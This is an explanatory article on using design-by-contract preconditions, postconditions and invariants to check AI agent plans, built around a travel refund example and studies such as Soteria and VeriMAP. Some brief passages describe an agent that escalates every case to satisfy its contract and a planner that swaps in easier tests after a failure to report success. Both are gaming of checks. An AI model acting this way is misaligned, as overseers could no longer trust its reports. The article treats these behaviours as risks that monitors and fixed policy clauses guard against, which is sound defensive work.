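# Design by contract as a template for checkable annotations on AI plans

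## Software contracts and how they map onto an AI plan

Design by contract is a method of building software in which every routine (a named piece of a program that other parts can call) comes with clauses stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true after it finishes. An invariant is a further kind of clause that must hold at every agreed checkpoint, whichever routine has just run. Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the programming language Eiffel, developed the method around 1990 and built it into the language. Each clause is an expression that is either true or false, so a machine can test it.

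An AI agent that books travel or handles refunds also works through calls, sending requests to tools such as a reservation system or a payment service and acting on the replies. In 2026 several research groups attached preconditions and postconditions to such calls, and some attached them to whole plans that an AI system writes before it acts. Most of the method carries over easily, but some of it depends on assumptions about programs that do not always hold for AI plans. Those assumptions are easiest to see in the logic Meyer built on.

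### Hoare's triples

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for claims about what a program does. In its present form a claim looks like this:

{P} C {Q}

The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P is true before the program C starts, the postcondition Q will be true when C finishes. Hoare originally put the braces around the program. Apt and Olderog (2019) explain in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* that later authors moved them to the assertions so that more assertions could be placed between the lines of a program. They also trace the idea of using assertions back to Alan Turing, who in 1949 wanted programmers to supply "a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually".

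Hoare's example divides x by y using repeated subtraction. All numbers are non-negative integers, and r will hold the remainder and q the quotient.

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y
    q := 1 + q
```

The claim about this program is

{true} C {x = r + y × q and r < y}

where the precondition "true" means that the program demands nothing of its inputs. With x = 17 and y = 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q counts from 0 to 3, and indeed 17 = 2 + 5 × 3. The proof does not follow any such run. It starts from the observation that x = r + y × q is true when the loop begins, because r equals x and q is zero. One pass through the loop cannot break the equation, since taking y from r and adding 1 to q leaves the sum as it was. So the equation still holds when the loop ends, after however many passes, and the loop ends only once r has fallen below y.

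Hoare pointed out that the triple covers only runs that finish. If y is 0, the loop subtracts 0 forever, and the triple is still true. To guarantee an answer, the programmer has to add the precondition y > 0 and prove separately that the loop stops. A plan can have the same gap, because a step that waits forever for a reply never breaks its postcondition unless someone has written a deadline into the clauses.

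Hoare also gave rules for joining triples. If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} both hold, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} holds for the two programs run in sequence. The first program's postcondition only has to imply the second's precondition, not match it exactly, because another rule allows a valid triple's precondition to be strengthened or its postcondition weakened. These rules are probably the most useful part of the logic for plans, since a plan is largely a sequence of steps that rely on one another.

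### From a proof notation to an agreement

A triple is a statement about a program and imposes no obligations on anyone. In *Design by Contract* (1991), Meyer reads the same formula as a job description. Whoever writes C wants P to be as strong as possible, so that there are few cases to handle, and Q to be as weak as possible, so that there is little to deliver. Whoever uses C wants the opposite. Meyer notes that the easiest job has the precondition "false", because no call is ever correct and any program will therefore do. On this reading, the two conditions divide the work between a client, which calls the routine, and a supplier, which carries it out.

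A year later Meyer, in *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), illustrated the division with a courier service in Paris:

| | Obligations | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg, no dimension above 2 metres, and pay 100 francs | The parcel reaches its recipient within four hours |
| Supplier | Deliver the parcel within four hours | No duty to handle parcels that are too big, too heavy or unpaid |

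One party's obligation is usually the other's benefit. An obligation in the table also protects the party that bears it, because the list is complete. A client who has met the stated conditions has no further obligations. Meyer calls this the No Hidden Clauses rule.

The contract also determines who is responsible for each condition. A condition belongs either in the precondition, where the client must guarantee it, or in the body of the routine, but never in both. Textbooks at the time recommended "defensive programming", in which every routine checks its inputs even if the caller has already done so. Meyer objected that redundant checks add code, which brings more errors. Even the client need not always test a condition. For example, a program that has just put an item into a queue can remove one without checking whether the queue is empty. A failed precondition indicates a bug in the client,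 and a failed postcondition indicates a bug in the supplier.

In Eiffel the clauses are part of the program text. The example below adapts the bank account class in Eiffel's *ET*, the language's online tutorial, to withdrawals. (A class describes a kind of object, here an account, together with the routines that act on it.)

```
class ACCOUNT
feature
    balance: INTEGER

    withdraw (sum: INTEGER)
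        require
            positive: sum > 0
            covered: sum <= balance
        do
            balance := balance - sum
        ensure
            reduced: balance = old balance - sum
        end

invariant
    never_overdrawn: balance >= 0
end
```

The keyword `require` introduces the precondition and `ensure` the postcondition. The word `old` refers to a value at the start of the routine, so `old balance` is the balance before the withdrawal. The class invariant must be true once the program has created an account and again after every call from outside, but it may be false while a call is running. In the tutorial's version, the balance must equal the total of all recorded deposits. A deposit routine that updates the list just before the balance makes the two briefly unequal.

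The clauses don't specify how the routine does its work. The Eiffel tutorial *Design by Contract and Assertions* gives the example of a clock. A program may store the time as hours, minutes and seconds or as a single count of seconds since midnight, but the contract for setting the seconds is the same either way. The clauses above also don't restrict changes to anything other than the balance. If the account had an owner's name, a routine could erase it and still pass. A fuller contract therefore adds a frame clause, which lists what the routine may change and requires everything else to stay the same.

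### Checking one run and proving all of them

Runtime assertion checking means evaluating the clauses on actual values while the program runs. In Eiffel, a programmer chooses how much to check in each class: nothing, preconditions only (the default), preconditions and postconditions, or these plus invariants and further assertions inside the routines. A false clause raises an exception, which halts the program unless the program contains code to recover. Clauses must not have side effects, because checking them would then change the state being tested.

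A passing check tells us only about that run. Suppose a programmer mistypes the division program and writes y < r where Hoare has y ≤ r. Dividing 17 by 5 still gives 3 with remainder 2, and every check passes. Dividing 15 by 5 gives 2 with remainder 5, and the postcondition fails because the remainder should be smaller than the divisor. The checks therefore catch the mistake only if the program runs on inputs that trigger it. Trying to prove the program correct exposes the mistake without any test inputs, because a loop that stops when r ≤ y cannot guarantee r < y.

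Meyer regarded proof as the ideal and called runtime checks a "highly useful, if theoretically imperfect" substitute. Industry mostly settled for runtime checks. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalls his surprise, on joining Microsoft Research after 1999, at finding that developers put assertions throughout their programs to locate errors during overnight tests and removed the slower ones before delivery. He had come to think it a mistake to treat proof and testing as rivals, since each adds evidence that a program is correct. Neither proof nor testing helps when the contract clause itself is wrong. A proof about a program also applies to the real machine only if the compiler and hardware behave as assumed, as Hoare noted in 1969. For an AI plan, the corresponding assumption is that the tools behave as their contracts specify, which is much less safe than trusting a compiler.

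### What an AI plan is

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model (LLM), a set of tools it can call, and an environment, such as a database, that the tools read and change. A plan is a graph whose nodes are stages of the work and whose arrows are moves from one stage to the next, most of them tool calls. Each arrow has a guard, a true-or-false condition on the data gathered so far, which determines whether the agent may take it. In one example, the agent looks up an airline reservation, computes the hours since the customer booked, and cancels if the figure is 24 or less. Otherwise it refuses. A whole procedure, such as "cancel" or "refund", can also serve as one step of a larger plan, with its own contract.

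The idea of describing an action by what it needs and what it brings about came to AI from planning research, not from Eiffel. *Contract2Tool* (2026) traces it to STRIPS, a planning system of the early 1970s, and to PDDL, a language that later standardised such descriptions. Software contracts also assign responsibility to a client and a supplier, and they bring decades of practice in evaluating the clauses on actual values at run time.

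The running example is an invented case in which a customer asks a travel agency to cancel a €240 booking. The terms allow this for a €60 fee, so the agency owes the customer €180. An AI system proposes a three-step plan: cancel the booking in the reservation system, refund €180 through the payment service, and email the customer to confirm.

The same system might propose this plan, approve it and carry it out. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* argues for separating these roles when the task is consequential. Generative models propose a variety of plans, independent critics help to select among them, and task-oriented agents carry out the chosen one in increments while other mechanisms monitor the results. One capable model could in principle fill several of these roles, but plans must exist outside the system that wrote them, in a form that the executing systems can act on. Drexler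 suggests that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection, but he doesn't specify what form plans should take. Contract clauses are a promising option because they state what the proposer took for granted, which a reviewer who reads only "refund €180" has to guess. If the plan states the premise "the booking is cancelled", the reviewer can dispute it and the executor can test it just before paying, without either having to trust or even see the proposer's reasoning.

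### Routine to step, supplier to tool

The correspondence runs as follows.

| In software | In an AI plan | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Step | Refund €180 |
| Client | The plan, acting through its executor | The agency's cancellation plan |
| Supplier | Tool | The payment service |
| State of the object | State of the systems acted on | Booking status, payment records, sent mail |
| Class invariant | Condition at every checkpoint | The customer never gets back more than €240 |
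| Assertion monitoring | Monitor, a program that evaluates the clauses | A check around each tool call |

*ToolGate* (2026) follows this pattern closely. Its system offers the model only tools whose preconditions hold in the current state, and checks each tool's result against its postcondition before updating the state. Hoare's composition rule also applies. The cancellation step should establish that the booking is cancelled, and the refund step should require it. A reviewer can check whether these conditions match without running the plan.

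Meyer's rule for subcontractors also applies when an executor replaces one tool with another. In Eiffel, a new version of a routine may require less than the original or guarantee more, but never the reverse, because clients rely on the original terms. If the usual payment service is down and the executor switches to one that also requires the customer's card number, which the plan never collected, the switch breaks the contract even though both services can make refunds.

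Checks serve a different purpose in AI plans than in most software. The Eiffel tutorial recommends full monitoring during development and usually little or none in the finished product, on the grounds that a correct program never violates its assertions. A plan for one customer's cancellation may run only once, with real money and no earlier debugging phase, so a check on the refund has to block an incorrect payment before it is made. Meyer mentions a similar use of checks, to tolerate errors that remain in a released system, and calls it the less frequent use, but it is likely to be the main one for AI plans.

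### Where the mapping strains

Hoare's 1969 paper opens with the premise that all the consequences of running a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. When a language model executes a plan, however, the plan's text does not determine what will happen. In Soteria's standard mode, the model receives the plan as guidance and is free to choose which tool to call, and He and colleagues accept that it may deviate from the plan. A proof about the plan covers only the runs in which the model follows it, so they add a monitor that tests every proposed call.

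*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent programs where the code calls a model and acts on the reply. It applies the Hoare triple to the model call itself and concludes that the postcondition never holds by construction and that "it holds only where the program checks it". This matters because 48% of the model outputs traced in the study either decide which operations run next or go straight into an interpreter, and 73% of those never reach a person.

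Weng and colleagues' grading of constraints by strength fits the running example. The agency could instruct the model never to refund more than €180, which works until the model errs or is misled by hostile text. It could compare the amount with €180 in ordinary code before each payment. Or it could give the model a refund tool that takes only a booking number and computes the amount itself, so the model can't enter a wrong sum. In the programs, 67% of the constraints placed on the request to the model were of the weakest kind. Weng and colleagues also tested 60 mechanisms by which missing constraints might do damage. Of these, 38 worked on running systems, and enforcing the constraint with a small code change stopped all 38.

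Part of Meyer's case against redundant checks is that the calling code, or client, may skip a test when the surrounding code already guarantees the condition. A model gives no such guarantee, even when the previous step of the plan clearly established what the next one needs, so an AI plan needs some of the double checking that Meyer wanted to remove.

The other difficulty is that an AI plan can change state outside its own program. When Eiffel evaluates `balance = old balance - sum`, it compares numbers in the program's own memory, whereas the agency's refund changes a ledger that belongs to a payment company. According to the Eiffel tutorial, assertions govern the relationship between two software modules, not between a module and an external device or a human. Meyer recognised part of this problem in 1991, when he noted that a program may test that a file is readable and then find that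 another program has destroyed it before the reading starts. A plan that acts through other organisations' systems faces this risk at nearly every step.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) deals with this by sorting the facts that a contract may mention. The agent controls which calls it makes, their arguments and their number, while the environment controls tool results, user input and permissions. The contract then takes the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, the agent's guarantees hold". This is a fair way to judge an agent, but an implication with a false premise is true, so the contract counts as kept whenever an assumption fails. Suppose the contract assumes that the payment service reports success, and the service reports an error. The agent has then kept its contract, but the customer is still short €180. Even a report of success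 is only a message from the payment company. The agency's program cannot tell from its own variables whether the money has reached the customer's account, which is the postcondition that the customer cares about.

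## Writing a step's premises and promised effects as checkable clauses

Although the agency can't see its customer's bank account, it can query its own reservation system, the fare rules and the payment company's records. A contract for the refund has to rest on what those sources return. An author can write one for any step as follows:

1. List the facts that the step relies on, including the obvious ones.
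2. For each fact, name the query that reads it and the system that answers.
3. Write the promised change as an equation between the new value and the old one.
4. Add any invariant that the step could break, and a frame clause that limits what it may change.

### The contract for the refund

The plan's second step reads "refund €180". That amount is right only if the customer paid €240, the fee is €60 and the booking is cancelled. In a notation modelled on Eiffel, the full contract looks like this:

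```
step refund_180 (b: BOOKING)
    require
        paid:       payments.amount_paid (b) = 240
        fee_read:   fare_rules.cancellation_fee (b) = 60
        cancelled:  reservations.status (b) = "cancelled"
        room_left:  payments.refund_total (b) + 180 <= 240
    ensure
        refunded:   payments.refund_total (b)
                        = old payments.refund_total (b) + 180
        same_card:  payments.latest_refund (b).card
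                        = payments.original_charge (b).card
    invariant
        capped:     payments.refund_total (b) <= 240
    changes only
        the refund records of b
```

Naming the query matters because a model can get a plausible figure from the wrong place. If the customer's email mentions a €60 fee and the model copies it, the plan looks the same as one based on the fare rules. The clause `fee_read` requires the monitor to look up the fee, and `cancelled` matches what the cancellation step promises.

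The clause `refunded` compares the refund total before and after the payment, so the monitor must record the total before the payment is made. The clause also settles an ambiguity in the instruction "Refund the price less the fee". If the agency had already sent this customer €50 as an apology for a late reply, the instruction could mean that all refunds should add up to €180, which leaves €130 to pay, or that the agency owes €180 on top of the €50. The clause specifies the second meaning, and anyone at the agency who disagrees can see that and change it.

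The clause `room_left` prevents a double payment. Without it, if the executor ran the step a second time by mistake, the total on entry would be €180, which is within the €240 cap, and the second payment would raise it to €360. The postcondition would hold, because 360 = 180 + 180. The invariant would fail, but only after the money had been paid. `room_left` turns the invariant into a precondition by replacing the total's current value with its future value. "Total ≤ 240" becomes "total + 180 ≤ 240", so the step may start only if earlier refunds come to €60 or less. Hoare's logic uses the same substitution to work backwards through an assignment such as x := x + 180. The substitution is worth making for any step that the agency can't undo.

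The frame clause protects every other booking, as well as this customer's reservation, which the refund step has no reason to change. The clause is harder to enforce than to write, because nobody can reread the payment company's whole ledger after each step.

The ban on side effects in clauses also applies to the queries they use. Side effects are a greater risk in plans than in ordinary programs because almost every clause calls somebody else's system. For instance, a card check that places a temporary hold on the customer's money is unsuitable as a clause.

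### When a query returns nothing

A clause such as `fee_read` can't always be marked true or false, because the fare system might be down or have no entry for this ticket. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) adapts design by contract to AI agents that work inside companies. It gives each required piece of evidence one of four statuses: the lookup returned a value, found nothing, failed, or returned something too old to rely on. If any required item lacks a usable value, the agent must hold back or pass the case to a person rather than act on a guess, and it must name the missing item.

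Song demonstrates the rule with a small program that divides a demand for electric power between two data centres. In one test, the demand is 600 kW, one site has 400 kW to spare, and the other has no record. A version that uses a common programming idiom treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kW. The version with a contract reports insufficient evidence and names the site whose record is missing. When the second site's record does show zero, both versions correctly report the shortage. The demonstration used no language model, so it shows how the rule works but not how often agents would break it.

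For the refund, an empty answer from the fare rules does not mean that the fee is zero. If the agent took it that way, the customer would get €240. But an empty list of earlier refunds probably means that nothing has been refunded yet, provided that the payment company's records cover every refund and the agency never pays any by bank transfer. Song leaves it to the contract's author to decide what an empty answer means for each source, because that depends on what the source covers. The author should also say how old an answer may be.

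### Demanding and tolerant preconditions

The contract above makes the plan responsible for cancelling the booking before requesting the refund. Meyer calls this the demanding style. A tolerant refund tool would also accept an active booking, and would then have to handle it, perhaps by cancelling it first. Meyer allows that the choice is partly a matter of taste, and recommends whichever version makes the whole system simplest. His experience with Eiffel's libraries favoured demanding routines, each of which does one well-defined job.

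One objection to a demanding supplier is that it forces all its clients to write the same test. Meyer answers that it depends on what the clients would do when the test fails. If they would all do the same thing, the precondition is too strong, and the supplier should handle that case. If they would do different things, each client needs its own test anyway, because the supplier lacks the information to choose between them. A general-purpose stack module, for example, has no basis for deciding what should happen when a program tries to remove an item from an empty stack.

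A workable rule is that a tool should handle a problem itself only if every plan would handle it the same way. Every plan would ignore a stray space in a booking number, so the tool might as well remove it. But if a booking is still active, one plan should cancel it and carry on, while another should stop because the customer has changed their mind. The refund tool should therefore require a cancelled booking and leave the decision to the plan.

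An AI plan still needs some of the double checking that Meyer opposed. Programmers also check twice when their code has callers they don't control. In *Contracts in the Wild*, Dietrich, Pearce and colleagues quote advice from Oracle, the company behind Java, against using assertions to check a public method's arguments. Java turns assertions off by default, but a public method must always check its arguments. The payment company will likewise validate each request, whatever the agency's plan promises.

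A monitor avoids most of the extra code that Meyer objected to. It can test the preconditions at every tool call, even when the previous step has just established them, without adding a line to the steps. The tests add a query or two per call, which seems reasonable for a step that moves money.

### How much a postcondition should promise

A postcondition can be true of every correct result and still accept wrong ones. Consider a function that removes from a list every number that occurs more than once, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. GPT-4 proposed the postcondition that each number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list. That is correct, but a function that always returns an empty list also satisfies it. A complete postcondition would also require that every number occurring once in the original appear in the result, in the same order.

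The example comes from Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, who tested how well models turn a description in English into a postcondition. They used 164 short Python problems, each with a reference solution and, on average, 775 tests. They counted a postcondition as correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every test. To measure how much a correct postcondition was worth, they collected wrong programs for each problem, typically about 55, and computed

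score = (wrong programs that violate the postcondition on some test) ÷ (all wrong programs)

The postcondition "true" is correct and scores 0. Endres and colleagues asked the models either to capture the function's whole behaviour or to capture just one aspect of it. GPT-4, working from the description alone, did as follows:

| Request | Correct postconditions | Average score of the correct ones |
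|---|---|---|
| Whole behaviour | 63% | 0.85 |
| One aspect | 77% | 0.52 |

Postconditions that promised less were more reliable but less useful, and the kind of condition mattered even more. In a sample of 900 postconditions written for the narrower request, 47% included a test of the result's type, such as "the result is a whole number". These rejected 27% of the wrong programs on average. Only 17.5% equated part of the result with a computed value, but those rejected 89%. An equation such as "refund total = old total + 180" is therefore a stronger postcondition than a type test such as "the payment service returned a number".

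Endres and colleagues also tried the method on 525 historical bugs in Java projects, and the models' postconditions caught 64. All these figures are for models from 2023 and don't show what current models can do. There is probably still a tradeoff between promising more and being right, since each added promise could be wrong. Writing several short, named clauses, as in the refund contract, instead of one long condition can make this easier to manage. If `same_card` is wrong because the customer's card has expired, the agency can change that clause and keep the others.

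### What programmers write in practice

Programmers have written such clauses for decades, so their habits give some idea of what to expect. Estler, Furia and colleagues (2012), in *Contracts in Practice*, followed 21 open-source projects in Eiffel, C# and Java through more than 7,700 revisions. They deliberately picked projects that use contracts, and even there coverage was far from complete. In 14 projects, at least 35% of public routines had a precondition or a postcondition, and in 7 the share reached half. Ten projects had more routines with preconditions, nine had more with postconditions, and two had equal shares, though preconditions tended to contain more clauses.

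Most of these clauses were simple. In the C# projects, 80% to 96% of preconditions included a test that a reference was not null, meaning it pointed to an actual object. Statements about every element of a collection were very rare. Comparisons with an old value appeared in up to 39% of postconditions in some Eiffel projects, at most 2% or 3% in the Java projects, and hardly ever in C#.

Estler and colleagues found that programmers changed the body of a routine much more often than its contract. An agency could hope for the same stability in its refund clauses, which should not need rewriting when the model or prompt changes, as long as the refund policy stays the same.

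Meyer, one of Estler's co-authors, rejects the claim that "real programmers don't write contracts". In *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017), he cites a study by Chalin as confirming that programmers naturally write contracts once they have a notation and a method. Most programmers have no such notation in their language. Dietrich and colleagues searched 176 popular Java projects, chosen without regard to contracts, for 25 substitutes that Java programmers use for contract notation. The most common was an if-statement that throws an exception when an argument is invalid. They found such exceptions in 155 projects but Java's own `assert` statement in only 52. A few projects accounted for much of the total use.

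Ferreira, Mendes and colleagues later surveyed 2,390 open-source Android apps in *Contract Usage and Evolution in Android Mobile Applications*. In the latest versions of the Java apps, 65% of the clauses that could be classified were preconditions, 23% were postconditions and 12% were invariants. In apps written in Kotlin, a newer language, the figures were 30%, 39% and 32%.

These proportions depend heavily on how the researchers counted. Both surveys treated every exception of this sort as a precondition and left `assert` statements unclassified. Ferreira and colleagues also counted any relevant label on a method as a postcondition, and about a tenth of the postconditions in the Java apps are labels that only tell a checking tool to ignore a warning. So the evidence that programmers generally prefer preconditions is weaker than it looks.

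The evidence that they prefer easy clauses is stronger, and GPT-4's tendency to write type tests also suggests this. A null test takes a few seconds to write, while the refund equation takes more thought and, in a plan, also needs a query before and after the step. Anyone who asks a model to write contracts for a plan should probably request that equation explicitly, because a contract of easy clauses can look thorough and still allow a wrong payment.

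### More than one acceptable outcome

So far the refund step has had one correct result, but an agent handling the whole case may have several. If the fare rules are unavailable, for example, the agent should pay nothing and ask a person. Song therefore defines the postcondition of an agent's task as a class of acceptable outcomes, any of which satisfies the contract. The class can include abstaining, which means withholding an action because evidence is missing, and escalating, which means passing the decision to someone accountable. Song separates both from asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request, because each indicates a different problem.

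Ordinary results can vary as well. In the power example, one test requires 1,300 kW from two sites that can supply up to 1,000 kW and 500 kW. The check accepts any split that adds up to 1,300 kW and stays within both limits. An agent may also gather its evidence in any order unless the contract fixes one.

Meyer would not put a refusal into the refund step's contract. In his method, assertions state the conditions under which a routine works, while expected special cases belong in ordinary branches of the program. Both views can hold if the contracts sit at different levels. The refund step keeps its single outcome, and the plan as a whole gets a postcondition with two branches:

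```
plan cancel_and_refund (b: BOOKING)
    ensure
        if every premise has a usable value and holds:
            payments.refund_total (b)
                = old payments.refund_total (b) + 180
        otherwise:
            payments.refund_total (b)
                = old payments.refund_total (b)
            and staff_queue.has_case (b)
```

The condition on the first line is needed because an agent could satisfy a contract that allowed "a refund or an escalation" by escalating every case. Song guards against this by sorting results into five classes, from worst to best: a prohibited action, an incorrect conclusion, an avoidable abstention, an appropriate abstention and a correct resolution. A company can then limit avoidable abstentions and allow no prohibited actions. An outage at the payment company breaks the contract above, as it should, because every premise held and the customer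 still hasn't received the money.

Song also asks for more than one successful run before a company releases an agent. A test case passes only if the agent satisfies the contract in all of k independent trials, with k between 3 and 5. An agent that keeps a rule in 95% of runs will keep it in all five runs only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For rules about safety, authority and abstention, every test case has to pass.

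An average can hide a failure of this kind. In an example with invented numbers, Song describes an agent that approves product reviews. A new prompt raises its overall pass rate from 91% to 93.5%, but the agent now publishes three reviews that contain personal data. A separate threshold for the privacy rule blocks the new prompt's release.

### Clauses in code and clauses in plain language

A program can evaluate every clause in the refund contract. The plan's last step, the confirmation email, is harder to specify in such clauses. In a 2003 interview, Meyer described three kinds of property that are hard to express formally.

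Some properties concern the world outside the program. If a routine turns a pixel red, its author may want to promise that a person looking at the screen will see red. A clause can't test that, but it can test that the pixel's stored colour value lies within a certain range, which Meyer thought was usually enough. For the email, a clause can test that the mail server accepted a message containing the figure €180 and addressed to the customer's registered address, but not that the customer knows about the refund.

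Meyer also mentioned the promise that everything else stays the same. It is easy to state that a new item is now last in a list, but harder to state that all the others are still there, unchanged and in order. He believed that Eiffel could express such conditions, although many programmers still wrote them as comments. The third difficulty was performance. "Responds within half a millisecond" might refer to the slowest response or to the average, and an average requires further assumptions about how response times vary. Similarly, a refund deadline of "within five days" should specify whether these are calendar days or banking days, and when the count starts.

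Another option now is to write a clause in English, such as "The email promises nothing beyond the refund", and let a language model judge whether it holds. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, a system that uses both forms. Its planner, GPT-4.1, divides a task into subtasks, gives each a named output in a fixed format, and writes the tests that the output must pass. Some tests are Python assertions, and others are instructions to a model acting as judge. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, carries out the subtasks without seeing the overall task.

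If any test fails, the executor retries with the error message or the judge's explanation, up to three times by default. If the retries also fail, the planner writes a new plan. Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with GPT-4.1 alone, a similar planner without tests, and one whose judge only compared each output with its instructions. The table gives the percentage of tasks each solved.

| Tasks | GPT-4.1 alone | Planner, no tests | Planner, general judge | VeriMAP without replanning | VeriMAP |
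|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Short programs | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 93.9 |
| Harder programs | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 40.5 |
| School mathematics | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 93.6 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 32.0 | 41.2 |

VeriMAP did best on all five sets, but its lead was sometimes small. It beat GPT-4.1 alone by 0.4 points on the olympiad problems and by 4 points, or three problems out of 74, on the harder programs. Results with other planners were mixed. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the olympiad problems, against 58.6% for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, it answered 64.6% of the news questions, against 84.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone.

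Much of VeriMAP's benefit came from replanning, as the column without replanning shows. Replanning added about 9 points to VeriMAP's scores on both the harder programs and the olympiad problems. For the planner with the general judge, it added nothing on the programs and about 5 points on the olympiad problems. A specific failed test seems to give the planner more information about what to fix than a general verdict does. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the tests, because the rival planners also lacked VeriMAP's fixed output formats.

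One olympiad problem shows what a specific test can catch. It asks for a value of x that never solves

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

whatever the value of a. Both systems reached the candidates x = 2 and x = −2. Putting x = 2 into the equation gives 16 = 0, which is never true, so 2 is a correct answer. Putting in x = −2 gives 0 = 0, which is always true, so −2 is wrong. The general judge accepted −2. VeriMAP's plan passed the original equation along to a later subtask, where a Python test exposed the error, and the executor corrected it.

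The tests still made many mistakes. On the olympiad problems, Xu and colleagues report that VeriMAP's tests accepted wrong work in 55.4% of cases, and the system's final answer was wrong in 58.8%. If both are shares of all the problems, as seems likely, nearly every wrong answer had passed its tests. This is partly because a system that retries until its tests pass will mostly be left with errors that those tests can't detect. On the two programming sets, where most tests were Python, the tests also often rejected correct work, in 18.6% of cases on the short programs and 21.6% on the harder ones. A Python clause gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong if the planner wrote the wrong condition.

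It makes sense for the agency to write every clause about money in code and leave only matters such as the email's wording to a model. Song similarly uses deterministic tests for rules about safety, authority and missing evidence, but lets a model grade qualities such as the neutrality of an explanation once someone has compared its grades with those of human experts. If the grader can't reach a conclusion, Song counts the result as a failure for safety and abstention rules and leaves it out of the score for quality rules.

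VeriMAP's planner writes new tests whenever it writes a new plan. If a correct but difficult test caused the failure, the next plan may contain an easier one, and the system will report success. In a related setting, Song forbids an automated process that improves an agent from changing the criteria that determine its score. On the same principle, the agency could let the planner draft most of the refund contract, but take the €240 cap and the original-card rule from its own policy and keep them fixed across retries.

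## Checking the plan against its contracts before it runs

With a contract on every step, a program can find some of a plan's mistakes before the agent calls any tool. It chains the contracts together by taking what the plan has established so far, adding the condition of the branch it is on, and testing whether the next step's precondition follows:

known so far ∧ branch condition ⇒ precondition of the next step

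Here ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". If the implication fails anywhere, the plan relies on something that it has not established.

### A refund plan that never reads the fare rules

Suppose the AI system proposes the following plan for the €240 booking:

```
1. Read the payment record.
   Continue only if paid = 240 and refund_total = 0.
2. Cancel the booking.
3. Refund €180.
4. Email the customer.
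```

Before step 3, the plan has established two facts about payments and one about the booking. The refund contract has four preconditions, so the checker has to prove this:

paid = 240 ∧ refund_total = 0 ∧ status = "cancelled"
⇒ paid = 240 ∧ **fee = 60** ∧ status = "cancelled" ∧ refund_total + 180 ≤ 240

Three of the four conditions follow, but the condition on the fee does not. If the fee were €90, everything on the left would still be true, but the agency would owe €150 instead of €180. The fee for this booking is €60, so the plan would have paid the right amount. The check still rejects the plan because nothing in it establishes the fee.

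The obvious repair is to read the fare rules and continue only if the fee is €60. Chaining would accept that step either before or after the cancellation. The agency should put it before, because a plan that cancels first and then finds a €90 fee has already made a change the customer might not have wanted at that price. The checker will enforce this order if the agency adds the €60 fee to the cancellation step's preconditions.

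The proof also depends on frame clauses. The plan reads the refund total in step 1 and relies on it in step 3, with a cancellation in between. Some reservation systems might automatically issue a refund when a booking is cancelled, which would make the total nonzero. If the cancellation tool's frame clause limits the tool to changing the booking's status, the checker can still rely on the total being zero. Without a frame clause, a careful checker has to discard that fact and require the plan to read the total again.

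### How Soteria checks a plan

Before a plan written by a language model runs, Soteria checks it against tool contracts and policy rules. In a one-time setup, a model drafts these contracts and rules from a company's written policy and tool descriptions, and people then correct them. The tool contracts cover only the inputs and outputs of a single call. A requirement about earlier events, such as "cancel before refunding", becomes a policy rule about the sequence of calls.

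The planner writes its plan as a graph in a small programming language. Each move between stages makes at most one call, and every path must end in a stage marked either as completed or as safely halted. For every stage, Soteria works out a symbolic state, which is a formula covering all the values that the plan's variables could have at that point. Each move adds its guard and the postcondition of the tool it calls:

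state at the next stage = state at this stage ∧ guard ∧ postcondition of the call

Where two paths meet, Soteria joins their formulas with "or". For example, if a plan reads the fare rules only for customers without insurance, the state after the paths meet is "the fee is 60 or the customer is insured", which doesn't imply that the fee is 60.

Soteria then asks Dafny, a program that tries to prove claims about code automatically, to establish three properties.

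| Property | What Dafny has to prove | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tool preconditions | State ∧ guard ⇒ the tool's precondition | It requests a refund of an amount that could be negative |
| No dead ends | Every stage is reachable, and at least one guard is true wherever the plan branches | It has branches for fees of €0 and €60 but none for €90 |
| Policy rules | Every rule holds for the whole call history at each end point | It cancels a booking without a required check |

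For the policy rules, the proof keeps a log of each relevant call with its position, inputs and result. One airline rule requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling a reservation, that the passenger has not already flown any part of it. Every cancellation in the log must therefore come after a flown-status check on the same reservation that returned "true". A plan that looks up a reservation, computes its age and cancels it if it is under 24 hours old has no such check in its log. Dafny can't prove that the plan follows the rule, so Soteria rejects it.

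The proof also records which tool results contributed to each variable, so a rule can require a refund amount to depend on a reservation lookup. The travel agency's plan would fail this rule because the planner typed in 180 as a constant. To pass, the plan would have to compute the amount from the price and the fee. A formula with an arithmetic mistake could still pass, because the rule only requires the lookup to have contributed to the amount.

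When a proof fails, the planner receives a message identifying the problem and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. If no version passes every check, Soteria normally runs the version that passed the most checks and warns the executing model about the rules it could not prove. A stricter mode runs only fully verified plans and blocks every call the plan does not allow at that stage.

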